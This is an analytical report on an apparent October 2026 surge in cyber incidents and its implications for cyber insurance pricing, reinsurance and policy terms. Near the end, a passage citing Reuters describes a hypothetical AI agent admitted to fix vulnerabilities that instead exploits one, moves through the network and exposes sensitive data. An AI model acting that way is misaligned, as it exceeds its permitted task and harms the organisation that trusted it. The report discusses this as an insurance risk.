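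The PHP flaws are the more likely cause of a cluster of reports. They affected a large part of the web, and companies had eleven days, counting the 21st, to notice a problem and report it before the window closed. They would also complicate Schnur's account of AI's role, because researchers rather than criminals used AI to find them. If dozens of clients sent precautionary notices after seeing governments take their websites down, AI would have caused those notices even if no attacker had used it.

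The Binance theft could have contributed much less. Binance is one victim, so a broker that counts incidents would record at most one, however large the loss. Other companies may have kept money on the exchange and reported the theft to their own insurers, but they had only three days to do so before the end of October. The theft may also have made some executives more worried about small problems in their own systems.

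Neither event easily explains what the response firms described. Segal said that a series of intrusions had worn out Sygnia's teams before the calls of 29 October, and Rapid7's volume climbed all year. Several firms also reported increases for the whole of October, and the PHP patches didn't come out until almost three weeks into the month. A large cluster of PHP reports could have raised the counts for the last ten days of October, but it would have added to a rise that had already begun.

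May also had a mass event, when the criminal group ShinyHunters stole data from Canvas, a learning platform that thousands of schools and universities use. The group claimed to have around 275 million records from about 8,800 institutions, and Resilience calls the theft the dominant supplier incident of the half-year in its claims. The intrusion was in the news by 12 May, six days before Marsh's May window opened, so many of the institutions had probably told their insurers before it opened. If enough of them were Marsh clients, the first half of May was busier than the second, and a comparison that started two weeks earlier might have shown a smaller increase.

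### What Americans reported in June and September

Almost all the companies that have published October figures learn about attacks because a customer contacts them. A poll can also reach people who may never have told anyone. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports that the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos polled American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. The June poll is a baseline from around the time Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a powerful model.

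How much "no detectable increase" rules out depends on the size of the polls. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes the method Epoch AI and Ipsos used for a different poll, which ran from 9 to 11 October and had 2,015 respondents. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling home addresses, so people can't volunteer, and weights the answers to match the US census. Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals for the poll's results.

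Suppose the June and September polls each had 2,000 respondents, and 10% reported an incident in June. The 90% margin of error on the difference between the two polls would be about 1.6 percentage points, and somewhat more after weighting. A rise from 10% to 11% would fall within that margin, but a doubling to 20% would far exceed it. If only 2% had reported an incident in June, the margin would be about 0.7 points, and a doubling to 4% would still clearly exceed it.

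The period a poll asks about also matters. A question about the past month would show a doubling over the summer in full, but answers about the past year given in June and September cover nine of the same months. If the rate doubled in June and stayed there, the share of people affected in the past year would rise by only about a quarter by September, for example from 10% to 12.5% or from 2% to 2.5%. Polls of 2,000 people would probably detect the larger change but could easily miss the smaller one.

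These results don't contradict Marsh's, because the polls asked people while Marsh counts companies, and their experiences can be very different. Someone whose email account is hacked may tell a pollster but has no reason to call a commercial insurance broker. When criminals steal a company's customer records, the company may notify its insurer within a day, but the customers may not learn of the theft for months. The polls also ended before October, so they would miss even a very large rise that month.

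The polls do count against the broader claim that AI had already made ordinary Americans much more likely to become victims by the end of the summer. AI-written phishing and cloned voices are as easy to use on individuals as on companies, so if AI fraud had been growing very fast since the spring, September's answers should have shown some sign of it. The polls also make it a little less likely that Marsh's two windows were points on a steep, steady rise that affected everyone. They fit better with a rise that began in October or one that mainly affected organisations.

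By contrast, Epoch AI (2026) found that the number of high- and critical-severity software flaws made public spiked in July, far above the record of roughly 490 a month from before Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic says its Project Glasswing alone has found more than 10,000 such flaws, about 20 months' worth at the old record rate. Part of the spike may reflect greater interest in looking for bugs. By September, the new flaws had produced no visible rise in the number of adults affected. Any rise may be delayed, because attackers need time to use what researchers publish, but the number of known flaws is a poor substitute for a count of victims.

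### Other brokers and insurers

The best comparison for Marsh would be another large broker's count for the same weeks. Aon counts incidents among its American clients by quarter and by year, and includes errors and omissions claims, as Marsh's older counts did. Aon's *North America* (2025) covers years up to 2024, when the total was 1,228, or about 47 incidents a fortnight. Cyber incidents and litigation, one category in the count, grew by 31% that year, faster than the total. Aon attributed part of the growth to the CrowdStrike outage and the attack on Change Healthcare. Aon has not published a figure for October 2026.

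About 1.54% of policies at Coalition, an insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, had a claim in 2025, a relative increase of 3% from 2024 (Risk & Insurance, *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*, 2026). Marsh's American and Canadian clients reported 29% fewer claims that year. The two counts moved in different directions well before October 2026, so it is not very surprising that Kroll's and Huntress's did too.

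The two companies serve very different customers. Between 16% and 21% of Marsh's cyber policyholders reported an event in each year of its earlier study, more than ten times Coalition's rate. Customer size explains some of the gap, since Coalition's rate is 5.72% among businesses with revenue above $100 million and 1.21% among those below $25 million. The types of claim differ too. Hacked email accounts and fraudulent transfers made up 58% of Coalition's claims.

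Some types of claim at Coalition also changed more than its total did. Claim frequency rose by 15% for hacked business email, fell by 18% for transfer fraud, and hardly changed for ransomware. The flat totals at Sophos and Huntress could hide similar shifts, for instance if AI made one type of attack more common while better defences reduced another.

Only Resilience has published figures that extend into 2026. Its clients average about $2 billion in revenue, so they are probably more similar to Marsh's clients than Coalition's are.

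| Half-year | Claims per 100 policies | Share of claims with a loss | Claims with a loss per 100 policies (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 49.6 | 6.3% | 3.1 |
| July–December 2024 | 38.6 | 7.2% | 2.8 |
| January–June 2025 | 33.7 | 7.3% | 2.5 |
| July–December 2025 | 40.5 | 6.3% | 2.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 45.9 | 3.4% | 1.6 |

Claims had therefore been rising for a year before Marsh's October window, but from a low point. In the first half of 2026 they were still below the level of early 2024. Much of the increase came from lawsuits over wrongful data collection, which don't involve hackers. These lawsuits rose from 7.3% of claims to 16.7% in a year. Without them, the claim rate would have risen 22%, from 31.2 to 38.2 per 100 policies, instead of 36%.

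Over the same year, claims that cost Resilience or its clients money fell by more than a third per 100 policies. Some of that fall will disappear as bills come in for recent claims, because a claim from June may not have produced one by the time Resilience counted it. Still, the fall resembles what Rapid7 saw in October, when the number of incidents rose but the number of severe ones did not.

Resilience's figures also suggest that Marsh's May fortnight may have been quiet. If Marsh's incidents followed Allianz's seasonal split, its clients would have reported about 47 a fortnight in the first half of 2025. A 36% rise, like Resilience's, would bring that to 64 in spring 2026, compared with the 48 that Marsh counted. October's 105 would then be about 65% above a normal spring fortnight. But Marsh's and Resilience's clients may simply have had different years, as Marsh's and Coalition's did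 in 2025.

### Official surveys, leak sites and published attacks

Government surveys use much better samples than company records, but they come out too slowly to cover October. In the latest edition of the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 43% of businesses and 28% of charities had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, according to Enterprise Security Tech. The figure for businesses was in line with the previous edition. Phishing affected 38% of businesses, so it reached most of those that had a breach or attack.

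Even an edition that covered October 2026 might barely show a rise like Marsh's, because the survey measures the share of businesses that had any breach in twelve months. If attacks arrive independently, a yearly share of 43% corresponds to an average of 0.56 attacks per business per year. Doubling the rate for one month would raise the share to about 46%.

Leak sites, where ransomware gangs name victims to put pressure on them, provide a quicker count. The security company Check Point counted 2,122 new victims on more than 70 such sites in the first quarter of 2026, according to Resilience. That is about 330 a fortnight. Resilience also says extortion cases rose by roughly 30%. It describes the period as a year in one place but elsewhere starts the comparison in the third quarter of 2025, which would make the growth considerably faster. Check Point's count ends in March, seven months before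 Marsh's October window.

A leak-site count for October would be useful because it doesn't depend on victims reporting anything. But victims that pay quickly may never appear on a site, and gangs too busy to collect a ransom may also be slow to post names. Criminals also invent breaches. A post on a criminal forum claimed that someone had broken into the main customer database of an online retailer, one of Resilience's clients. Investigators found that the attacker had only logged in to customers' accounts with passwords from older leaks and mixed in public data.

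Another count, the public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), covers only published reports of attacks in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. It had 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 200, or 2.5 times the 2025 total. The share in which AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself, instead of only assisting a person, rose from 16% (13 of 80) to 45% (79 of 177).

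These numbers measure publicity as well as crime, according to the site. Journalists and security companies were looking much harder for AI in 2026. Only 57 of the 289 reports since 2023 have two or more independent publishers. The database also counts operations, not victims, so a campaign against hundreds of organisations can add a single entry. The database supports the view that attackers were using AI more and letting it do more of the work, but it doesn't show how many of the incidents counted by Marsh or the response firms involved AI.

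### How independent are the counts?

The October figures come from several companies but are not fully independent. A manufacturer that reports a breach to Marsh, calls Sygnia and then hires Kroll could appear in three companies' records. The firms also follow the same news, and a flaw in widely used software would make nearly all of them busier at once. Reuters gathered both Marsh's figures and the survey during a month when people were already talking about a surge.

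The agreement between Marsh, Kroll, LevelBlue and Rapid7 is still useful because they keep separate records and have different customers. They are unlikely to have all gained clients, changed definitions or picked unusual weeks in ways that produced a rise in the same month, so a problem peculiar to Marsh probably doesn't explain most of its increase. A single large event, or greater caution after frightening headlines, could explain the rise because either would have affected all four companies.

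Epoch AI's polls are the most independent evidence because they don't rely on victims' calls or a security company's records, but they cover only the period up to September. Resilience's claims records end in June 2026, and Coalition's end in December 2025. None of the three covers October, and none shows anything like a doubling before then.

The counts point to a real increase in the incidents that organisations noticed and reported in October, most likely of 40% to 70% from a year earlier, though two of the 13 companies with figures saw no rise. Marsh's increase probably falls in or near that range after seasonal adjustment. The evidence for a rise in severe incidents is much weaker. None of the October counts separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so they support Schnur's claim of a rise much more strongly than Schnur's explanation for it.

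## What does the rise mean for the price and terms of cyber insurance?

Cyber insurance prices were still falling when October's incidents happened. One fortnight with many incidents is unlikely to reverse that, because prices depend on what claims cost over a year or more. But insurers are already changing which customers they accept, what security they expect and how they word their policies.

### Prices before October

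Insurers raised cyber prices sharply in 2020 and 2021 after a surge in ransomware. Marsh's price index shows that prices have been falling since the third quarter of 2023, as Dyson (2026) reported for S&P Global, though they are still above their level before 2019.

The index compares prices with those a year earlier. Prices fell 6% worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 (Marsh, 2025) and 7% in the fourth, according to Cash.Online's *Prämienrückgang in der Industrieversicherung setzt sich fort*. *Ceny ubezpieczeń na świecie spadły o 6% w drugim kwartale 2026 roku* shows falls of 5% in each of the first two quarters of 2026, and ECO's *Preços dos seguros comerciais no mundo caem 5% no terceiro trimestre* (2026) gives a fall of 4% in the third. A typical client that renewed every summer therefore paid about 10% less in 2026 than in 2024.

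Price changes varied widely around these averages. In early 2026, US prices were close to flat, while British prices fell by 7% on average. British companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion got cuts of 19%. Serena France-Hayhurst, who leads UK cyber placement at Marsh, told Dyson that the market there was "a bit of a bloodbath".

ECO reports that companies renewing between July and September also negotiated higher limits, lower retentions and agreements that fix prices for longer. Insurers therefore entered October covering more risk for less premium, and some of them can't raise prices at the next renewal.

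Marsh's third-quarter figures cover no renewals after September. Marsh published them on 21 October, the day the PHP patches came out. The next index, probably due early in 2027, will be the first to show whether October changed anything.

### How more incidents become higher prices

Insurers judge whether their prices are high enough mainly by the loss ratio, which is the cost of claims divided by premiums:

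loss ratio = (claims per policy × average cost per claim) ÷ average premium per policy

*Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports from regulators' data that the loss ratio in the United States rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, the highest since the ransomware surge. The number of claims rose by 20%, but the number of policies rose by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. The average premium per policy at domestic insurers fell by about 21%, partly because prices fell and perhaps also because many of the new policies were small. A loss ratio can therefore get worse even when each customer is less likely to claim.

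To see what a rise in frequency would do, suppose an insurer collects $100 million a year in premiums. It pays $53 million in claims and spends 30% of its premiums on commissions, salaries and other expenses, leaving a profit of $17 million. It receives 950 small claims that cost it an average of $20,000, or $19 million in total, and 50 large ones that average $680,000, or $34 million. The table shows its loss ratio if claims double while prices and the average cost of each type of claim stay the same.

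| Which claims double | For two months | For a full year |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 62% | 106% |
| Only small claims | 56% | 72% |
| Only large claims | 59% | 87% |

The insurer breaks even when claims equal 70% of premiums. If all claims double for two months, its profit falls by about half, to $8 million. If they double for a year, it loses $36 million and has to raise prices by 51% to break even.

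The number of incidents is a poor guide to these costs. If Marsh's 48 incidents in May had the same mix as this insurer's claims, doubling the small ones would have raised the count to 94, while doubling the large ones would have raised it only to 50. Yet the 2 extra large incidents would have cost insurers almost twice as much as the 46 extra small ones. A single $10 million payment would also add more to this insurer's loss ratio than two months of doubled claims.

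The insurer's cost also rises quickly once an incident exceeds the retention. With a retention of $500,000, a $600,000 incident costs the insurer $100,000. If slow containment raises the total to $900,000, the insurer pays $400,000, four times as much. Schnur said companies are taking longer to contain attacks, and that could matter more to insurers than the number of incidents.

Two Japanese insurers have published figures for October, The Straits Times reports. Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber notifications, and Sompo's claims were 2.5 times their average for the year to September. Tripling claims for one month adds as much as doubling them for two months, so the insurer in the example would have a loss ratio of 62%. Tokio Marine similarly expects some effect on its annual results, but within the losses it had planned for, and it still expects its cyber business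 to make a profit in the year to March 2027.

Even if claims stay high, prices will take time to rise. Most policies last a year, so an insurer can reprice only about a twelfth of them each month. David Warr, who manages the cyber portfolio at the insurer QBE in Britain, told Dyson in June that if claims kept increasing, insurers would raise prices for the industries under attack rather than for everyone.

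*Soft Market, Hard Reality*, which S&P Global Ratings published before October, describes two possible paths. Insurers may raise prices gradually and stay profitable, or they may keep competing on price until they make losses, perhaps for several years, and then raise prices sharply and offer less cover. S&P Global Ratings thought the gradual path more likely because US price cuts were already slowing. October's incidents probably strengthen that view if they make insurers more cautious before large losses arrive. But a full year of incidents at double the old frequency would make the second path much harder to avoid.

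### A growing market with falling prices

GlobalData, a research company, expects worldwide cyber premiums to rise by 6.9% to $16.6 billion in 2026, and by 10% to $18.3 billion in 2027, as businesses respond to more frequent attacks. Reuters reported this forecast in the same article as Marsh's figures.

The reinsurer Munich Re puts the market at nearly $15 billion in 2025 and about $28 billion in 2030, which requires growth of about 13% a year. GlobalData's forecast implies a slightly larger market in 2025, about $15.5 billion, but slower growth, to $18.3 billion in 2027. Premiums would then have to grow by about 15% a year to reach Munich Re's figure for 2030.

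Total premiums depend on how much cover customers buy as well as on its price, so neither forecast means that insurance will become more expensive. If prices fall by 4% in 2026 and premiums still grow by 6.9%, customers must be buying about 11% more cover.

Many companies could buy more cover. Large US companies have average limits of $120 million, but about ten losses a year have exceeded that amount over the past five years, according to Swiss Re figures in Digital Insurance. Swiss Re considers 40% of large firms underinsured, and most small ones have no cyber policy. At Sompo, inquiries about buying more cover have tripled. Fear of cyber incidents can therefore increase insurers' income before it increases their prices, and new customers may even keep prices down if insurers compete for them.

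### Why losses that come together are worse

Cordonnier and Davis of Marsh Re argue that faster attacks will change the timing of losses as well as their number. If attackers exploit a flaw in widely used software before most organisations have patched it, many policyholders can suffer losses within days of each other. Cordonnier and Davis describe this correlation as the main problem, and say some insurers may conclude that they need much more reinsurance. Marsh Re earns money by arranging reinsurance, but the argument holds up even if readers don't trust the firm.

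Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 losses a year, and between 80 and 120 in most years. At a loss ratio of 70%, it would collect about $143 million in premiums, enough to pay for a bad year. If the risk doubled to 2%, the insurer would expect about 200 losses a year and could double its prices.

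Now suppose that half of the original risk comes from a shared event that has a 5% chance of happening each year and hits 1,000 policyholders. The average is still 100 losses a year, but a typical year has only 50, and about one year in twenty has 1,050, which cost more than seven years' premiums. Even if the price is right on average, the insurer won't have collected enough to cover those losses if the event comes in the second year. It therefore needs a lot of capital, or someone else to take the risk.

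S&P Global Ratings calls cyber one of the most heavily reinsured types of insurance. Most of this reinsurance is quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of an insurer's premiums and losses. A reinsurer can spread ordinary losses across many insurers, but a single software flaw may hit customers of all of them at once.

Reinsurers pass on only a limited part of this risk. They can sell some of it to investors through catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a specified disaster happens, but S&P Global Ratings counted only one new cyber deal in 2026, worth $35 million. S&P attributes this mainly to cheap and plentiful reinsurance, and expects insurers to use such bonds more if reinsurance becomes scarce.

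Clusters of claims can occur without an attack. Claims Journal put insured losses from November's Microsoft outage at $100 million to $700 million. Based on GlobalData's premium forecast for 2026, that would add 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points to the worldwide loss ratio.

### Coalition's two warnings

The PHP flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, looked like the kind of event Marsh Re described. Jones (2026), in *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell*, reported that AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, called them a scenario that had long worried cyber insurers. Yet by early November, millions of attack attempts had led to few claims.

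The insurer Coalition warned on 2 November that this calm was temporary. *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026) summarises the reasons that Coalition's chief underwriting officer, Tiago Henriques, gave in a blog post. Attackers can easily use the flaws to crash a server, but taking it over is hard because servers keep moving programs around in memory and the attacker has to find the right place. PHP also runs in many versions, so an exploit that works on one server may fail on the next. A break-in normally becomes a claim only weeks later, when the attacker steals data or leaves a ransom note.

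This weakens the case that PHP2Shell caused Marsh's October count. If Henriques is right, few of the break-ins would have become claims by 31 October, although worried clients could still have sent precautionary notices. Attackers also concentrated on Europe, where about 14% of organisations faced attempts, more than double the North American rate, according to Legal 500's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Marsh's figures, however, most likely cover the United States and Canada.

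It also complicates Marsh Re's argument. The flaws were shared, but differences between servers seem to have spread the losses out, and Hinton reports that AM Best, CyberCube and Moody's expected a long series of losses instead of a single catastrophe. AI could weaken that protection by making it easier to adapt an exploit to each version. The training company OffSec says researchers at Wiz used AI to do in a week what once took a top team months.

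Coalition also warned that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums as email compromise and financial fraud become more common, Underhill (2026) reported in *Coalition* on 16 November. Coalition's claims give this some support. Woods (2026), in *Viewpoint*, reports that Coalition's overall claims frequency was fairly stable from 2022 to 2025, but claims for hacked business email rose by 30% in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Woods sees growing evidence that AI contributed, because it can write phishing messages, steal logins and search inboxes.

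Travelers, a much larger insurer, saw a steeper rise. *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that its claims for email compromise and financial fraud were 57% more frequent in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. These claims make up about half of Travelers' cyber claims, so the total would have risen by about 22% if all other types had stayed level.

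Fraud of this kind is easier to insure than a mass event because the losses are mostly separate, and insurers can see the trend and charge for it.

### Choosing customers and rewriting policies

Insurers can respond to AI by being more selective about customers without raising prices for everyone. Coalition scans its policyholders' internet-facing systems. Its UK managing director, Tom Draper, told Dyson that insurers need to scan when deciding whom to insure, because attackers are scanning too. Tokio Marine may cap payouts or tighten terms for riskier customers.

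How fast a company patches is becoming part of this judgement. Hinton cites a Chubb endorsement that gives policyholders 45 days to patch a published flaw. Many would miss that deadline. Moody's found a median patching time of 87 days, and at that pace the patching model leaves about 70% of systems unpatched after 45 days. The deadline would also have been far too late for the PaperCut attacks, which began four days after the security notice.

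Companies that use AI agents can also expect more questions about them from insurers. In *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (Hurley, 2025), Diana Kelley of the security company Noma Security said insurers would probably want a person to approve an agent's external actions involving sensitive data. She said they would also want agents to have access only to what each task requires, and companies to keep records of what the agents did.

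The wording of policies is less settled. Most cyber policies are written for a security event, such as a hacker or an employee getting into systems without permission. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* gives the example of a company that lets an AI agent into its network to fix vulnerabilities. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the network and exposes sensitive data. The company has a loss, but no hacker was involved and the agent had permission to be in the network.

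Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing in August how their policies treat AI-related losses. Most were clarifying how existing language applies to AI instead of excluding AI, and QBE said its cyber policies still cover an AI-related event that leads to a conventional cyber incident. But some executives were discussing exclusions for cases where a single AI model contributes to losses at many organisations at once, or where an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision. Some insurers may not regard a loss from such a decision as a cyber loss.

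The first kind of exclusion would protect insurers from clustered losses by making policyholders bear them. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. An exclusion for any attack in which criminals used AI would be harder to apply, since insurers often can't tell whether criminals used it.

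### What policyholders can do

Companies can act on all three of the weaknesses Marsh named: unpatched software, exposed systems and weak identity controls. The best evidence on which defences reduce claims also comes from Marsh's group, which compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* reports these results from 2025:

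- Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event.
- Each additional 25% of computers with endpoint detection and response (software that watches for signs of an intruder) went with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach.
- Companies whose multi-factor authentication resisted phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than those whose second login check did not.

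If these effects were causal and independent, a company that adopted the first and third measures and extended detection software from half of its computers to all of them would cut its risk by about 36%. That would offset a 56% rise in attacks, which is in the middle of the range for October. The real benefit is probably smaller, because companies that rehearse for breaches tend to be careful in other ways. The data also predate the tools attackers used in 2026.

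Patching is not among the four most effective controls in the study, but it still makes sense to patch internet-facing systems first, since faster exploits have made delay there more dangerous. Howard (2026) reports in *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* that, according to CyberCube, PHP is built into many products that customers can't fix themselves and may not know contain it. A company has to ask its suppliers about these products, or take them off the internet until a fix arrives.

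The simplest step for exposed systems is to look for them before attackers do, and some insurers will help. From December, Sompo is offering customers a service that monitors for vulnerabilities on the internet.

Identity controls also have to cover people who approve payments. In a fraud that Woods describes, an employee joined a video call with a deepfake of the parent company's chief executive, checked the payment instructions with a law firm that was also fake, and sent $190,000 to Hong Kong. The check would have worked only if the employee had called someone at the company on a number the employee already had.

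Policyholders should also read their policies before they need to claim. Bennett (2025), in *AI, Deepfakes, And Coverage Drift*, warns that many policies cover social engineering losses only up to a fraction of their limit, and that some pay only if the company followed a specified procedure for verifying payments. A definition of fraud that mentions only email may not cover a deepfake call. Because insurers are still competing for customers, companies have a good chance of changing these terms at their next renewal and of fixing the price for more than a year.
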